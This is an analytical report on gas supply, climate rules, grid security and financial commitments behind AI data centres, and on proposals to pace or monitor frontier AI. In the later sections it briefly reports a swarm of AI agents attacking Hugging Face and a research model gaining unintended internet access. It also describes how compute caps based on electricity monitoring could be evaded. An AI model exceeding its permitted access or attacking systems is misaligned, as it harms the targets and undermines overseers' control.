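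A 1 GW combined-cycle plant running at 60% of capacity burns about 1 bcm of gas a year. If developers build 38 to 57 GW of the on-site plants they have proposed, those plants will need roughly as much gas as the Gulf failed to ship this year. American production can cover this, but data centres and foreign buyers will be competing for the same gas by the early 2030s. If the American price doubled, fuel for a 1 GW data centre would cost about $140 million more a year, little more than 1% of the revenue that Pandey and colleagues estimate for it. The same increase would be a much heavier burden for households whose utilities passed it on.

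Gulf countries have plenty of gas but are risky places to use it. The IEA expects gas demand in the Middle East to fall by around 4% in 2026, the first drop since 1993, partly because the war has damaged production and processing plants. Gas that can't be exported by tanker is cheap locally, and data centres are in principle a good use for it because computing can be exported by fibre-optic cable. Investors will have to weigh that advantage against the attacks on data centres in the region.

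A 1 GW data centre paying European gas prices would spend about $525 million more a year on fuel than an American one at second-quarter prices, and about $1 billion more at October's price. A company earning $10 billion a year from the site could absorb the difference, but an ordinary cloud business might not be able to. High gas prices will therefore probably push the less profitable kinds of computing out of gas-importing countries first.

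Chip factories may be the larger worry for AI. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips and gets 48% of its electricity from gas, nearly all of it imported. According to an opinion piece at NDTV, Taiwan can store less than a month's supply of LNG, and South Korea, which makes much of the memory, can store less than two months' supply. The European Union can store about a third of the gas it uses in a year. In April, analysts quoted in The Star's *How prolonged Iran war could disrupt Asia tech industry* (2026) warned that a long war could slow chip production and data centre construction in Asia. Fortune (2026) cites a much milder Oxford Economics estimate of a 0.7% loss in Taiwan's industrial output. The evidence so far better supports the milder view, since the IEA found that the major economies had met rising electricity demand despite the lost LNG.

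A blackout at Taiwan's chip factories would hold back American data centres far more than a winter of high gas prices in Texas. Taiwan is negotiating to buy more LNG from the United States, which would make its chip production less dependent on gas from the Persian Gulf and more dependent on the gas fields that also supply American data centres.

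## Whether climate policy will limit AI

A carbon tax of $100 per tonne would add about $36 to the cost of each MWh from an efficient combined-cycle gas plant. A data centre that drew 1 GW continuously from such plants would pay about an extra $315 million a year. The United States has no national carbon price, but even one this high would probably have little effect on how much compute companies build.

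### What $100 a tonne would change

Epoch AI puts the yearly cost of a typical data centre with 1 GW of computing equipment at about $8.5 billion, counting chips, buildings, electricity and the return that investors expect. The chips run at 71% of full power on average, and cooling and other equipment add 14%, so the site uses about 7.1 TWh a year. The table shows what a carbon price would add, assuming emissions of 0.36 tonnes of CO2 per MWh for combined-cycle plants and 0.48 for typical on-site ones.

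| Carbon price per tonne | Combined-cycle power | On-site gas power |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | $128 million (1.5% of yearly cost) | $170 million (2%) |
| $100 | $255 million (3%) | $340 million (4%) |
| $200 | $510 million (6%) | $681 million (8%) |
| $400 | $1,021 million (12%) | $1,361 million (16%) |

The result depends somewhat on how long the chips last. Epoch AI's estimate of the yearly cost rises to about $13 billion if they last three years and falls to $7 billion if they last seven, so a $100 carbon price would add 2% to 3.6% for combined-cycle power. Figures from Foxconn, which builds AI servers, are similar. Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports a power bill of $1.3 billion a year and hardware depreciation about six times as large. The $315 million carbon cost would add 3.5% to the total of those two items.

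If a 3% rise in cost cut demand for compute by 3%, the industry could make up the loss in about two weeks by growing as fast as the largest AI data centre, which doubles in size every ten months. The rise would hurt companies with thin margins more. Pandey and colleagues estimate that a gigawatt of capacity earns $10 billion to $12 billion a year, which leaves $1.5 billion to $3.5 billion after subtracting Epoch AI's estimate of costs. A $100 carbon price would take 7% to 17% of that margin.

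The tax would have a much larger effect on the power system. Coal plants would pay about $92 per MWh and efficient gas plants $36, so the old coal plants that utilities are keeping open would run less. On the EIA's figures, electricity from a new combined-cycle gas plant would cost about $92 per MWh instead of $56, roughly the same as solar with a battery or a new reactor and well above onshore wind. Utilities would therefore have a reason to reconsider building gas plants. Most existing gas plants would stay open, though, because their unlocking prices are generally above $100.

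AI companies could also afford to buy cleaner power without a tax. If low-carbon power available day and night cost $50 more per MWh than gas, the owner of Epoch AI's data centre would pay about $355 million more a year, or 4% of the data centre's costs. Opening six months late would cost the owner $5 billion to $6 billion in revenue, at least 14 times the extra yearly cost of clean power.

In *AI*, an opinion piece for Canary Media, Lovins and Locke dispute that clean power is slower. They cite a solar and battery microgrid in Nevada that took four months to build, and an 850 MW Google data centre in Texas that will come online in 18 months instead of more than five years by using on-site solar, wind and batteries. These examples show that clean power can be quick where land and sunshine are plentiful. But Google is also installing gas turbines at a Texas campus, so even a company that knows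 how to build this way doesn't always do it.

### The rules in late 2026

| Instrument | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon price | None nationally; about a dozen states have one, but not Texas or Louisiana | In force for plants with more than 20 MW of fuel input |
| Carbon dioxide standards for power plants | Main standards repealed, the rest under threat, lawsuits pending | None for plants that pay the carbon price |
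| Air permits | In force, mostly issued by states | In force, issued by national or local authorities |
| Clean power for data centres | No national rule; some states bind utilities | No EU-wide quota; rules in Ireland and Germany |
| Limits on routine on-site gas | Only through individual permits | Only through individual permits |
| Moratoria | Statewide in New York; ended in Texas in November; many local ones | National limits on large sites in the Netherlands |

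Europe already charges most of the $100 a tonne in the example, since allowances cost roughly €60 to €90 a tonne during 2025. A European data centre with its own gas turbines would need to buy allowances, and grid power prices usually include their cost when gas plants set the price. Fuel is a bigger deterrent than the carbon price, because at second-quarter prices, gas for an efficient European plant cost about $109 per MWh, three times what a $100 carbon price would add.

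The Clean Cloud Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in April 2025, would charge data centres for emissions above a regional limit. The fee would start at $20 per tonne and rise by $10 a year plus inflation, reaching $100 after about eight years. Congress hasn't passed the bill.

### Emission standards and permits

In September 2026 the EPA repealed most of its 2024 power plant standards, including the strictest federal rule for new gas plants, which would have required heavily used new turbines to capture 90% of their carbon dioxide (EPA, 2026). The agency expects the repeal to save $310 billion. The repeal took effect on 16 November, according to the schedule in *EPA Power Repeal Tests Clean Air Act Limits* (Jones, 2026). Some efficiency standards remain, but the agency has proposed to rescind those too.

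Twenty-one states sued on 1 October to restore the 2024 standards. They argue that the agency ignored health effects, climate costs and available alternatives. A court could side with them, but developers are ordering equipment now and can't plan around a ruling that may be years away.

The legal basis for any future rule is also weaker. In February the administration revoked the endangerment finding, the 2009 conclusion that greenhouse gases threaten human health. *What does Trump's repeal of US 'endangerment finding' mean for climate action?* (Tandon, Keating and colleagues, 2026) explains that this finding triggered the legal duty to regulate those gases. S&P Global reports that the repeal will probably make it harder for later administrations to justify climate rules, and court challenges are under way.

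These repeals remove a possible future limit more than an existing one. Latitude Media notes that the power plant limits written under Presidents Obama and Biden never took effect. The 2024 rule also did not cover existing gas plants. A similar rule from a new administration in the 2030s would probably count gas plants being built today as existing plants and exempt them.

Air permits can cap a plant's running hours, but they mainly limit pollutants such as nitrogen oxides and fine particles. A developer can usually satisfy them with better pollution controls, which don't reduce carbon dioxide emissions.

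### Clean power requirements and on-site gas

Ireland has the most demanding rule for data centres. New sites must provide generation or storage and, after a phase-in of several years, cover 80% of their yearly demand with additional renewable power from within the country. Germany's 2023 energy efficiency law requires large data centres to match half of their electricity with renewable power, and all of it from January 2027. The governing coalition agreed in 2025 to cut the law back to EU requirements, which include no such quota. The EU requires data centres above 500 kW to report their energy use, but its goal of climate-neutral data centres by 2030 isn't binding.

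Some American states set clean power rules for the whole electricity supply. Virginia requires its largest utility to stop selling power from fossil fuels by 2045, with exceptions when reliability is at risk. In Illinois, a 2021 law requires gas plants to reach zero emissions by 2045, so a plant that opened there in 2030 would have 15 years to recover its cost. Such rules often apply to utilities' sales, so they may not cover a data centre that generates its own power.

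Xie and colleagues recommend limits on routine on-site fossil power, together with faster access to low-carbon electricity. No American state has a general limit of this kind. A limit of 1,000 hours a year for on-site gas plants would be ample for backup, and 1 GW of turbines would emit at most 0.48 Mt a year, compared with about 2.5 Mt at a 60% capacity factor.

The same limit would amount to a ban for data centres still waiting for a grid connection, which makes it the climate rule most likely to slow compute growth. SemiAnalysis projects that 40 GW of on-site power will be running by 2028, and much of it could not open under such a rule. A limit that applied only after a site connected to the grid would burden AI companies very little and still stop bridge plants from becoming permanent. But it would give companies a reason to delay connecting, so regulators would also need to set a final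 date.

### Statewide moratoria

On 14 July 2026, New York became the first state to pause large data centres. Governor Kathy Hochul's order halts projects of more than 50 MW for up to a year while officials study their effects on the grid, water, air quality and climate goals. *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026) reports that more than 12 GW of large projects were seeking grid connections in the state, and that 14 state legislatures had introduced bills to restrict data centres. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium earlier in the year, but the governor vetoed it. *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough* (Dalban, 2026) reports that a stricter New York bill is now on its way to Hochul.

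Texas matters far more, because developers are planning more AI capacity there than in any other state. In November 2025 Governor Greg Abbott wanted Texas to become an "epicenter of AI development", but on 3 August 2026 he stopped new data centres from connecting to the grid until regulators had audited their power, water and tax breaks. KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) found that this could delay about 300 large projects but left many others untouched. On 21 September he extended the pause to sites with their own gas plants, which need air permits, by telling the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centres (Cobler, *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*, 2026).

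The permit pause lasted eight weeks. Abbott lost his bid for re-election in November, and the agency has since resumed its reviews (Foxhall, 2026, *Texas officials resume environmental permits for data centers*). It has already approved a major permit for SpaceX. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has promised a new moratorium when she takes office in January, according to Focal News' *Texas Resumes Data Center Permits After Abbott's Pause* (2026).

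A Texas moratorium of a year or more could slow AI more than any carbon price under discussion. It would do less for the climate, because some projects would move to other states with similar gas plants.

### What the technology companies' climate targets say

Most large technology companies set their climate targets before the AI boom. The 2024 emissions below include those from suppliers, although Google's total leaves out some categories.

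| Company | Target | Emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Net zero by 2030, with carbon-free power at every hour | 11.5 Mt, up 51% since 2019 |
| Microsoft | Carbon negative by 2030 (removing more than it emits) | Up 23% since 2020 |
| Amazon | Net zero by 2040 | 68 Mt, up 33% since 2019 |

Google's net-zero plan calls for halving its 2019 emissions by 2030, but its emissions have risen. The law firm Bracewell (2026) describes Google's goal of carbon-free power at every hour as the clearest example of companies moving beyond matching their yearly electricity use with clean power purchases. Google reached 66% on the hourly measure in 2024, up from 64% a year earlier. At that rate, it would reach 78% by 2030.

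Companies have changed or dropped some of their lesser climate promises. In 2023, Google stopped claiming to be carbon neutral, and Amazon abandoned a goal of making half its shipments net zero by 2030. The Science Based Targets initiative, which checks corporate climate plans, delisted Amazon's commitment in 2023 and Microsoft's net-zero commitment in 2024, after both companies missed deadlines for submitting detailed targets.

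Amazon and Microsoft are keeping their climate goals, but Day and Chediak warn that the companies' gas plants could make those goals impossible to meet. If GW Ranch, the Amazon-backed project in West Texas, ran at 60% of its full planned 7.65 GW, it would emit about 19 Mt a year, or 28% of Amazon's 2024 emissions. The first phase alone would emit about 3.3 Mt, or 5%.

Companies face no legal penalty for missing these targets. The targets still gave them a reason to sign the nuclear contracts and buy large amounts of renewable power, but not a strong enough reason to wait for clean power when gas was available sooner.

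### Carbon capture and the case of Net Power

Carbon capture would in principle let a gas plant run all day with a tenth of the emissions. Net Power, an American company, has spent years trying to sell this technology, and its plans have become steadily less ambitious.

In late 2022 NET Power announced a plant of roughly 300 MW in West Texas that would have almost no emissions (Anchondo, 2025, *Tech company adds gas to low-carbon electricity plans*). The design, called oxy-combustion, burns gas in nearly pure oxygen, so the exhaust is mostly carbon dioxide and water, which are easy to separate. In November 2025 the company turned to ordinary gas turbines with equipment that removes carbon dioxide from the exhaust, Modern Power Systems reported. It planned an 80 MW plant that would cost $475 million to $575 million and open in early 2029 (MarketBeat, *NET Power Q4 Earnings Call Highlights*).

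In August 2026, Net Power (2026) also postponed carbon capture. After four months of talks with customers, it concluded that they wanted "speed-to-power, reliability, and scale". It will now build gas plants that release their carbon dioxide, and it may add capture in later phases. The company has fully written off its oxy-combustion technology, according to Quartr's *NET Power (NPWR) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026).

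Capture cost $5,900 to $7,200 per kilowatt, more than twice the recent quotes for a combined-cycle plant, but AI companies could have afforded it. At that price, 1 GW would cost at most about a sixth of the $44 billion that Epoch AI estimates for the data centre. Plant owners also receive $85 under federal law for each tonne they capture and store underground, which gives them the same incentive as an $85 carbon price on those tonnes. Net Power's experience therefore suggests that a moderate carbon price wouldn't have changed its customers' minds. However, Net Power is one small company with no financing in place for its Texas project, and buyers may have doubted that it could deliver.

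Carbon capture has little track record at power plants elsewhere. A gas plant in Bellingham, Massachusetts, captured carbon dioxide from a small part of its exhaust from 1991 to 2005 and sold it to the food industry. In May 2026, Net Power (2026) still hoped to open the first American gas plant with this kind of capture. Britain is building a much larger one at Teesside with government support. The best-known American project on a coal plant, Petra Nova in Texas, sold its carbon dioxide to an oil field and shut down its capture equipment in 2020 when oil prices collapsed. The coal unit kept running without capture until the equipment restarted in 2023.

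Some data centre projects still include carbon capture. Google has agreed to support a plant of more than 400 MW in Decatur, Illinois, that should capture about 90% of its emissions. NextEra and ExxonMobil plan a 1.2 GW plant in Louisiana, but in March Bracewell found no signed contract with a hyperscaler. Peterson (2026) objects in *Data Centers Are Not a License to Drill* that oil companies call such projects low-carbon although nobody has proved capture at the scale required.

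Carbon capture will be hard to add to a plant that opens without it. The owner needs space, a pipeline and a storage site, and has to spread the cost over many running hours. A turbine that drops to backup use once a grid connection arrives would never run enough to recover that cost.

### Who will defend the plants

Gas producers have the most obvious reason to resist later climate rules. If developers build 38 to 47 GW of on-site gas plants and run them at 60% of capacity, the plants would burn $6 billion to $7.5 billion of gas a year at 2026 prices. Chevron, which will sell power to Microsoft, would lose directly from a limit on on-site gas. Peterson adds that contracts between data centres and their power suppliers are usually confidential, so officials often can't check claims about how much power the sites need.

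Plant owners will resist rules that apply before they have recovered their costs, and utility commissions will often side with them because customers would be left with the debt. Workers probably have less political influence than they did for coal, because a large gas plant employs a few dozen people once construction ends, while coal also supported mines and the towns around them.

Counties can come to depend on tax revenue from data centres. In Loudoun County, Virginia, data centres provide close to half of property tax revenue, so closing them would mean large spending cuts or much higher taxes for residents. Texas is different so far. According to a headline on the page *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (The Gilmer Mirror, 2026), cities and counties there have given up $1 billion in taxes for minimal job guarantees. Officials who receive little revenue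 have less reason to defend a project, but that could change when the tax breaks expire, around the time a stricter climate rule might arrive.

The federal government's revocation of the endangerment finding could bind later governments, a form of institutional lock-in. CBS News' *EPA to eliminate limits on climate pollution from power plants* (2026) reports that the September repeal might also stop future administrations from regulating power plants' greenhouse gases.

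### Why the politics could go the other way

Events in Texas are the best evidence against this account. An oil and gas state with a governor who had courted AI companies stopped approving data centres within a year, and the winner of the election wants to go further. Data centres alone don't explain the vote, but Abbott clearly thought voters cared about them.

Electricity bills cause much of the anger. Lovins and Locke report that electricity rates rose by 16% in Illinois, 13% in Virginia and 12% in Ohio, compared with 6% nationally. Air pollution and water use also anger people near the sites. Unlike future climate damage, these harms affect people who can vote against the officials responsible.

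Rules prompted by this anger won't necessarily cut carbon dioxide. A requirement that data centres pay for their own power protects households, but developers can meet it by building gas plants. Concern about local air pollution does more to cut emissions, because it gives residents a reason to oppose gas turbines. Residents and climate groups together could win limits on the turbines' running hours that neither would get alone. New York's order includes climate goals among its reasons.

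### What early coal closures suggest

Governments have closed coal plants well before the end of their lives, usually by making a deal with the owners.

- Britain added its own charge of £18 per tonne to the European carbon price in 2015. Coal fell from about 40% of its electricity in 2012 to 5% in 2018, and the last plant closed in 2024. Most of the plants were several decades old, and gas initially replaced much of their output.
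- The Netherlands passed a law in 2019 to end coal power by 2030, although three of its plants had opened only in 2015 and 2016. The owners sued for compensation, and a Dutch court rejected their claims in 2022.
- Alberta agreed to pay coal plant owners more than C$1 billion to stop burning coal by 2030. They finished in 2024, mostly by converting the plants to gas.
- Germany promised €4.35 billion to two companies and about €40 billion to coal regions in return for an exit by 2038.

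The Dutch case is the closest parallel to today's gas plants because its plants were almost new. The Dutch government also set a long deadline and was willing to face power companies in court. American coal plants, by contrast, closed mainly because gas became cheaper, and there is not yet an equally cheap replacement for gas at every hour.

Buying out gas plants would be expensive but possible. The example 1 GW plant would still have about $1.5 billion of debt after 15 years. Paying that off to close the plant would avoid about 28 Mt of carbon dioxide, at $53 per tonne before the cost of replacement power. Buying out 38 to 47 GW would cost $57 billion to $71 billion. The cost would be much lower if regulators made data centres pay off their plants within the length of their contracts, because a plant paid off in 15 years would leave no debt for the public to buy out. Its owner would still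 want compensation for lost profits.

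## Security concerns and whether energy commitments make AI harder to slow

Large data centres can disturb the grid that supplies them, and in 2026 some became targets in a war. Many people who build AI also fear what it might do, and want governments to be able to slow its development. That may be harder because companies have already promised hundreds of billions of dollars for data centres and the power to run them.

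### When data centres drop off the grid

On the evening of 10 July 2024, a surge arrester failed on a 230 kV line in Northern Virginia. Automatic equipment kept trying to restore the line, which caused six short voltage dips in 82 seconds. Data centres protect their servers from dips with batteries that take over within milliseconds. Many of these systems also count the dips, and after three in a minute they move the building to its own backup power until someone reconnects it by hand. About 60 data centres switched to backup power at almost the same time, and the grid lost roughly 1,500 MW of demand.

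Power plants were then producing more than customers used, so their rotors sped up and the grid's frequency rose above its normal 60 hertz (Hz). The size of the grid determines how fast this happens:

initial rise per second = 60 Hz × lost demand ÷ (2 × energy stored in spinning rotors)

If a very large grid with 2,000 gigawatt-seconds of energy stored in its rotors suddenly lost 1.5 GW of demand, its frequency would rise by about 0.02 Hz a second. On a grid closer to the size of Texas's, with 240 gigawatt-seconds stored, the same loss would raise it by about 0.19 Hz a second. During the Northern Virginia incident, frequency on the huge eastern grid peaked at only 60.047 Hz, although operators also had to bring down high voltages. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, wants to stay below 60.4 Hz, and its studies put the largest sudden loss of demand the grid can absorb at about 2.6 GW. Three 1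 GW campuses disconnecting together would exceed that limit.

Besides batteries, EEPower's *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability* lists cooling equipment, customers' own protection settings and backup generator controls as possible triggers.

AI training also makes power demand swing, because thousands of chips compute in step and then pause together to exchange results. If the swings repeat at close to a natural frequency of the grid or a generator's shaft, the resulting oscillations can grow. Scientists from Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI warned in 2025 that such swings could "cause physical damage" to grid infrastructure, according to E&E News' *AI boom sparks rare warning of 'significant risks' to grid*. *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026), from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid, reports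 that NERC has already observed large load reductions and significant oscillations that develop within seconds, too fast for operators to respond.

### What the rules require so far

Planning studies had not predicted these losses of load, according to NERC (2026). In September 2025, NERC recommended better practices to utilities and grid operators, whose replies showed that most lacked adequate procedures. It therefore issued a Level 3 alert, its most urgent kind, on 4 May 2026. The alert also covers data centres built next to power plants (*Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control*).

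The alert contains seven "essential actions", starting with a list of the technical data that planners need from computing sites. Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026) explains that recipients had to answer 33 questions by 3 August but face no penalty if they don't carry out the actions. The alert went to utilities and grid operators, but the settings that caused the Virginia incident belong to the data centres.

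To close that gap, NERC plans to register large computing sites as a new category of grid user with mandatory standards, which FERC would have to approve (NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan* (2026)). Compliance should be affordable, since it mostly means changing battery settings, installing more storage and sharing data. I expect the rules to raise costs slightly and delay some connections, but not to limit how much compute companies can build.

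### Data centres as targets

On 1 March 2026, the day after the war with Iran began, drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a strike nearby damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon reported structural damage, power loss and water damage from firefighting. Cloud companies normally spread a service over several sites so customers barely notice when one fails, but this doesn't work if an attacker hits two at once. In April, Iran's Revolutionary Guards threatened the Abu Dhabi campus that OpenAI and its partners are building. The IEA sees such attacks as a sign that data centres have become critical infrastructure.

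Losing a site would hurt an AI company more than it would hurt a bank's cloud provider. OpenAI had about 1.9 GW of capacity at the end of 2025, so losing a one-gigawatt campus would have removed about half of it. The company could not have moved the work elsewhere, because other owners' AI chips were already in use.

An AI campus's power supply may be easier to hit than its servers. A campus without a grid connection depends on its own turbines and often on one gas pipeline, while a grid-connected campus depends on a few large transformers, which can take years to replace. Since 2022, Russian strikes have destroyed or damaged much of the capacity of Ukraine's large power plants, and Ukraine has responded partly by installing many small gas generators at scattered sites. Similarly, a campus running on a hundred engines is harder to disable than one with three large turbines, unless the engines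 share a pipeline.

An attacker who gained control of the servers at several campuses could, without explosives, shut them down together and cause a disturbance like the accidental one in Virginia. The IEA warns that AI is also making cyberattacks easier and more powerful.

These threats mostly affect where companies build, and they strengthen the case for the United States.

### Proposals to slow AI

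In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement about the prospect that AI will soon automate AI research. They worry that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone can understand or control, and that competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research, so that governments have the option of a slowdown. The statement has 1,171 signatories, up from 1,134 on the day it appeared (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*).

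In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He also cited an attack by a swarm of OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and that democratic countries coordinate limits and then seek agreements with authoritarian governments.

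Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) turned this into an outline for legislation with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The speed limit would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next. Amodei still considers a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The outline covers models and how companies train them, but not the construction of data centres and power plants.

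The federal government has chosen a lighter approach. At the end of September, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump also backed more data centres at the event (TechSpot 2026, *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*). People outside Anthropic responded coolly to Amodei's November proposals (Terry 2026, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*).

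Critics also question Amodei's credibility. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI riskier but notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei wrote his essay. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the company's share prospectus that Anthropic won't pace the frontier on its own and that its business plan depends on AI improving AI. Anthropic has taken some small steps alone, though. It delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to secure the model and improve alignment work, and it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research to make later models more capable (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

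### What Anthropic has promised to pay

The argument that energy and computing commitments make AI harder to slow is easiest to test on Anthropic, because it had to disclose its commitments before selling shares. It reported $895.4 billion in commitments in early November and raised the figure to $900.9 billion eight days later. The table combines EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) with Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026).

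| Commitment | Amount |
|---|---|
| Total, mostly for computing | $900.9 billion |
| Due in the year from October 2026 | $70.7 billion |
| Due by the end of 2030, including that year | $451.6 billion |
| Due later, nearly all by 2045 | $449.3 billion |
| Part that depends on conditions or that someone can still cancel (earlier filing) | $213.8 billion |
| Minimum payments to Google and Amazon (earlier filing) | $231.3 billion |

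The minimum payments are take-or-pay, so with some exceptions Anthropic owes the money even if its servers stand idle. But many of its customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice, as Herrera and Kahn (2026) report in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

If a slowdown held Anthropic's revenue at its level in the third quarter of 2026, about $68 billion a year, that revenue would nearly cover the first year of commitments. But from October 2027 to the end of 2030, the commitments average about $117 billion a year, $49 billion more than that revenue. The $131 billion Anthropic had on hand in October 2026, by Mowshowitz's count, would cover the gap for about two and a half years, and less once the company had paid salaries and other costs. Anthropic could therefore afford a pause of several months but not many years without growth. Amodei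 says the company plans for growth slow enough that the actual outcome should be worse only about one time in ten, which leaves some room for a slowdown.

A company with a take-or-pay contract, like one that has already paid for a gas plant, saves almost none of the committed money by pausing, and it loses the revenue its idle servers would have earned. It therefore has a strong reason to keep its servers busy, though not necessarily with training.

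Power is a small part of the cost of an AI data center, so most of the money a slowdown would put at risk is in chips and buildings. But the power commitments outlast the servers, so even if a long slowdown made the servers obsolete, the owner would still have a powered site and a good reason to fill it with new ones.

Debt increases the number of parties that would lose from a slowdown. Lenders have financed Anthropic's chips and data centres because Broadcom and Google provided guarantees, so both companies would lose money if a slowdown stopped the rent payments. Wang and Chen think debt-financed spending would make the boom more fragile, especially if the collateral's value depends on AI assets continuing to appreciate. AI chips are poor collateral in a slump because many owners would be selling them at once.

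Data centres create most of their local jobs during construction. Meta expected Hyperion, its Louisiana campus, to employ about 5,000 workers at the peak of construction but only about 500 permanently. A halt to building would therefore put far more people out of work than a halt to training, and counties that depend on data centre taxes would probably side with the construction workers.

### Pauses, halts and caps

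Companies with enormous commitments have already paused. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk*. Investors did not seem to mind Anthropic's delay. The company's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei announced it (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*). One morning's trading is weak evidence, though, and the delay may have been too short to affect profits.

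The cost of slowing depends a great deal on what exactly stops.

| What stops | What the servers can do | Who loses most |
|---|---|---|
| One company's training, for days or weeks | Other research, or serving customers | That company, if a rival gets ahead |
| Training of stronger models everywhere, for a year or more | Serve customers, probably with capacity to spare at first | Chip makers, cloud companies and their lenders |
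| Growth in total compute | Existing servers carry on as before | Owners of unfinished campuses, and utility customers in some states |

During a short pause, a company can use the same chips to answer customers' requests, so the power plants keep running. It can also use them for safety research, which is what Amodei wants the extra time for. Anthropic was short of capacity for its customers as recently as April 2026, so it could have used a few weeks of spare servers.

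A long halt is harder. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on computing to serve customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development. If all the research servers moved to serving customers, paid use would have to grow about fivefold to fill them. At the 47% revenue growth Anthropic reported for the third quarter, that would take roughly a year, if growth continued without new models and computing needs grew in line with revenue. It would take longer if every company halted at once, because they would all have spare capacity and cut prices to attract the same customers. Some servers would probably stand idle in the meantime, but most power plants would still be needed within a year or two.

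Orders for new servers would fall sooner than electricity use, because much of the planned capacity is for training that would no longer happen. A long halt would affect lenders and utilities through this lost demand for new capacity. Developers would cancel data center campuses, and a utility that had started building plants for them would have to find other customers.

If a company instantly stopped a gigawatt training run, even briefly, the grid would suddenly lose load, much as it did in Virginia. The Southwest Power Pool's limit on sudden changes in demand would require a slower shutdown unless batteries or other computing work absorbed the unused power.

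Energy commitments affect a cap on total compute more than the other options, because servers that can't be installed can't be switched to other work. The timing of a cap matters more than the size of the commitments. A developer that gives up a 1 GW campus before construction might lose about $100 million in deposits and fees, compared with up to $49 billion once it is finished. By mid-2026, developers had built or started building only about 19 GW of the 189 GW of gas plants proposed for American data centres. A cap agreed soon would therefore strand relatively little investment, but the losses would grow as developers start building more campuses.

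Energy commitments explain only part of the resistance to slowing AI. *Pacing the Frontier* cites competitive pressure, and Amodei's main arguments against a pause are the benefits of AI and the danger of authoritarian states building it first. These reasons would remain even if companies had no long-term energy commitments. The commitments add to the pressure mainly by requiring revenue to keep growing.

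### Counting compute by its electricity

The buildout also makes AI easier to monitor. The AI policy researchers Girish Sastry and Lennart Heim argued with colleagues in 2024 that compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms, because outsiders can detect, measure and withhold it, and because only a few companies make the chips. Gigawatt campuses are easy to detect because they need land, permits and large power connections, and are visible to satellites during construction. The IEA already uses satellite images to track AI-specific data centres, and found that their capacity had more than tripled in 18 months.

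A site's electricity use puts a rough ceiling on how much computing it can do. A site with 1 GW of Nvidia GB200 racks, at 145 kW each, would have about 6,900 racks, which together could perform at most 1.2 × 10²¹ operations a second. If training achieves 30% of that, the site would need about three days to reach 10²⁶ operations, the threshold above which California's AI safety law treats a model as a frontier model. In 60 days it could reach almost 2 × 10²⁷, so an inspector with the site's electricity readings could rule out a training run much larger than that over the same period.

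Estimating a site's computing from its electricity use depends on knowing which chips it contains. Huawei's 2025 system needed 2.3 times as much electricity as Nvidia's for the same computing, so an inspector who mistook one for the other would get the estimate wrong by that factor. Small sites are also harder to identify. Xie and colleagues found clear public evidence of AI use at fewer than half of their candidate sites. A company trying to evade a cap could split its training among many ordinary-looking data centres joined by fibre, though the training would be less efficient.

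Electricity readings are a poor guide to what a data centre's chips are doing. A site that draws 1 GW may be training a new model or answering questions from millions of people, and most proposals to slow AI depend on telling the two apart. The pattern of power use offers a clue, because training tends to produce large, synchronised swings while customers' requests follow the working day. But the batteries operators install to protect the grid also smooth out those swings. An inspector would need a meter between the batteries and the servers to see them, and a company could still disguise its load by mixing the two kinds of work.

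Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment to pacing. Electricity data could help them check whether a company had told them about all its large sites. The data would be most useful between countries, where neither side is likely to accept the other's inspectors in its laboratories. The United States and China have so far agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which is a much smaller step than sharing electricity data.

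### What on-site power changes

A data centre that generates all its own electricity can avoid several organisations that would otherwise know about it. It needs no connection study or utility contract, and no grid operator measures its load. If it has no grid connection, it may also fall outside NERC's new standards.

Much of the evidence remains, since turbines, cooling equipment and pipelines are visible from above. In 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, used aerial thermal images to show 33 turbines running at xAI's Memphis site, although the company had applied for permits for 15. Air permits often name the equipment too, but under Mississippi's exemption for temporary turbines, a site can run for months before receiving a permit.

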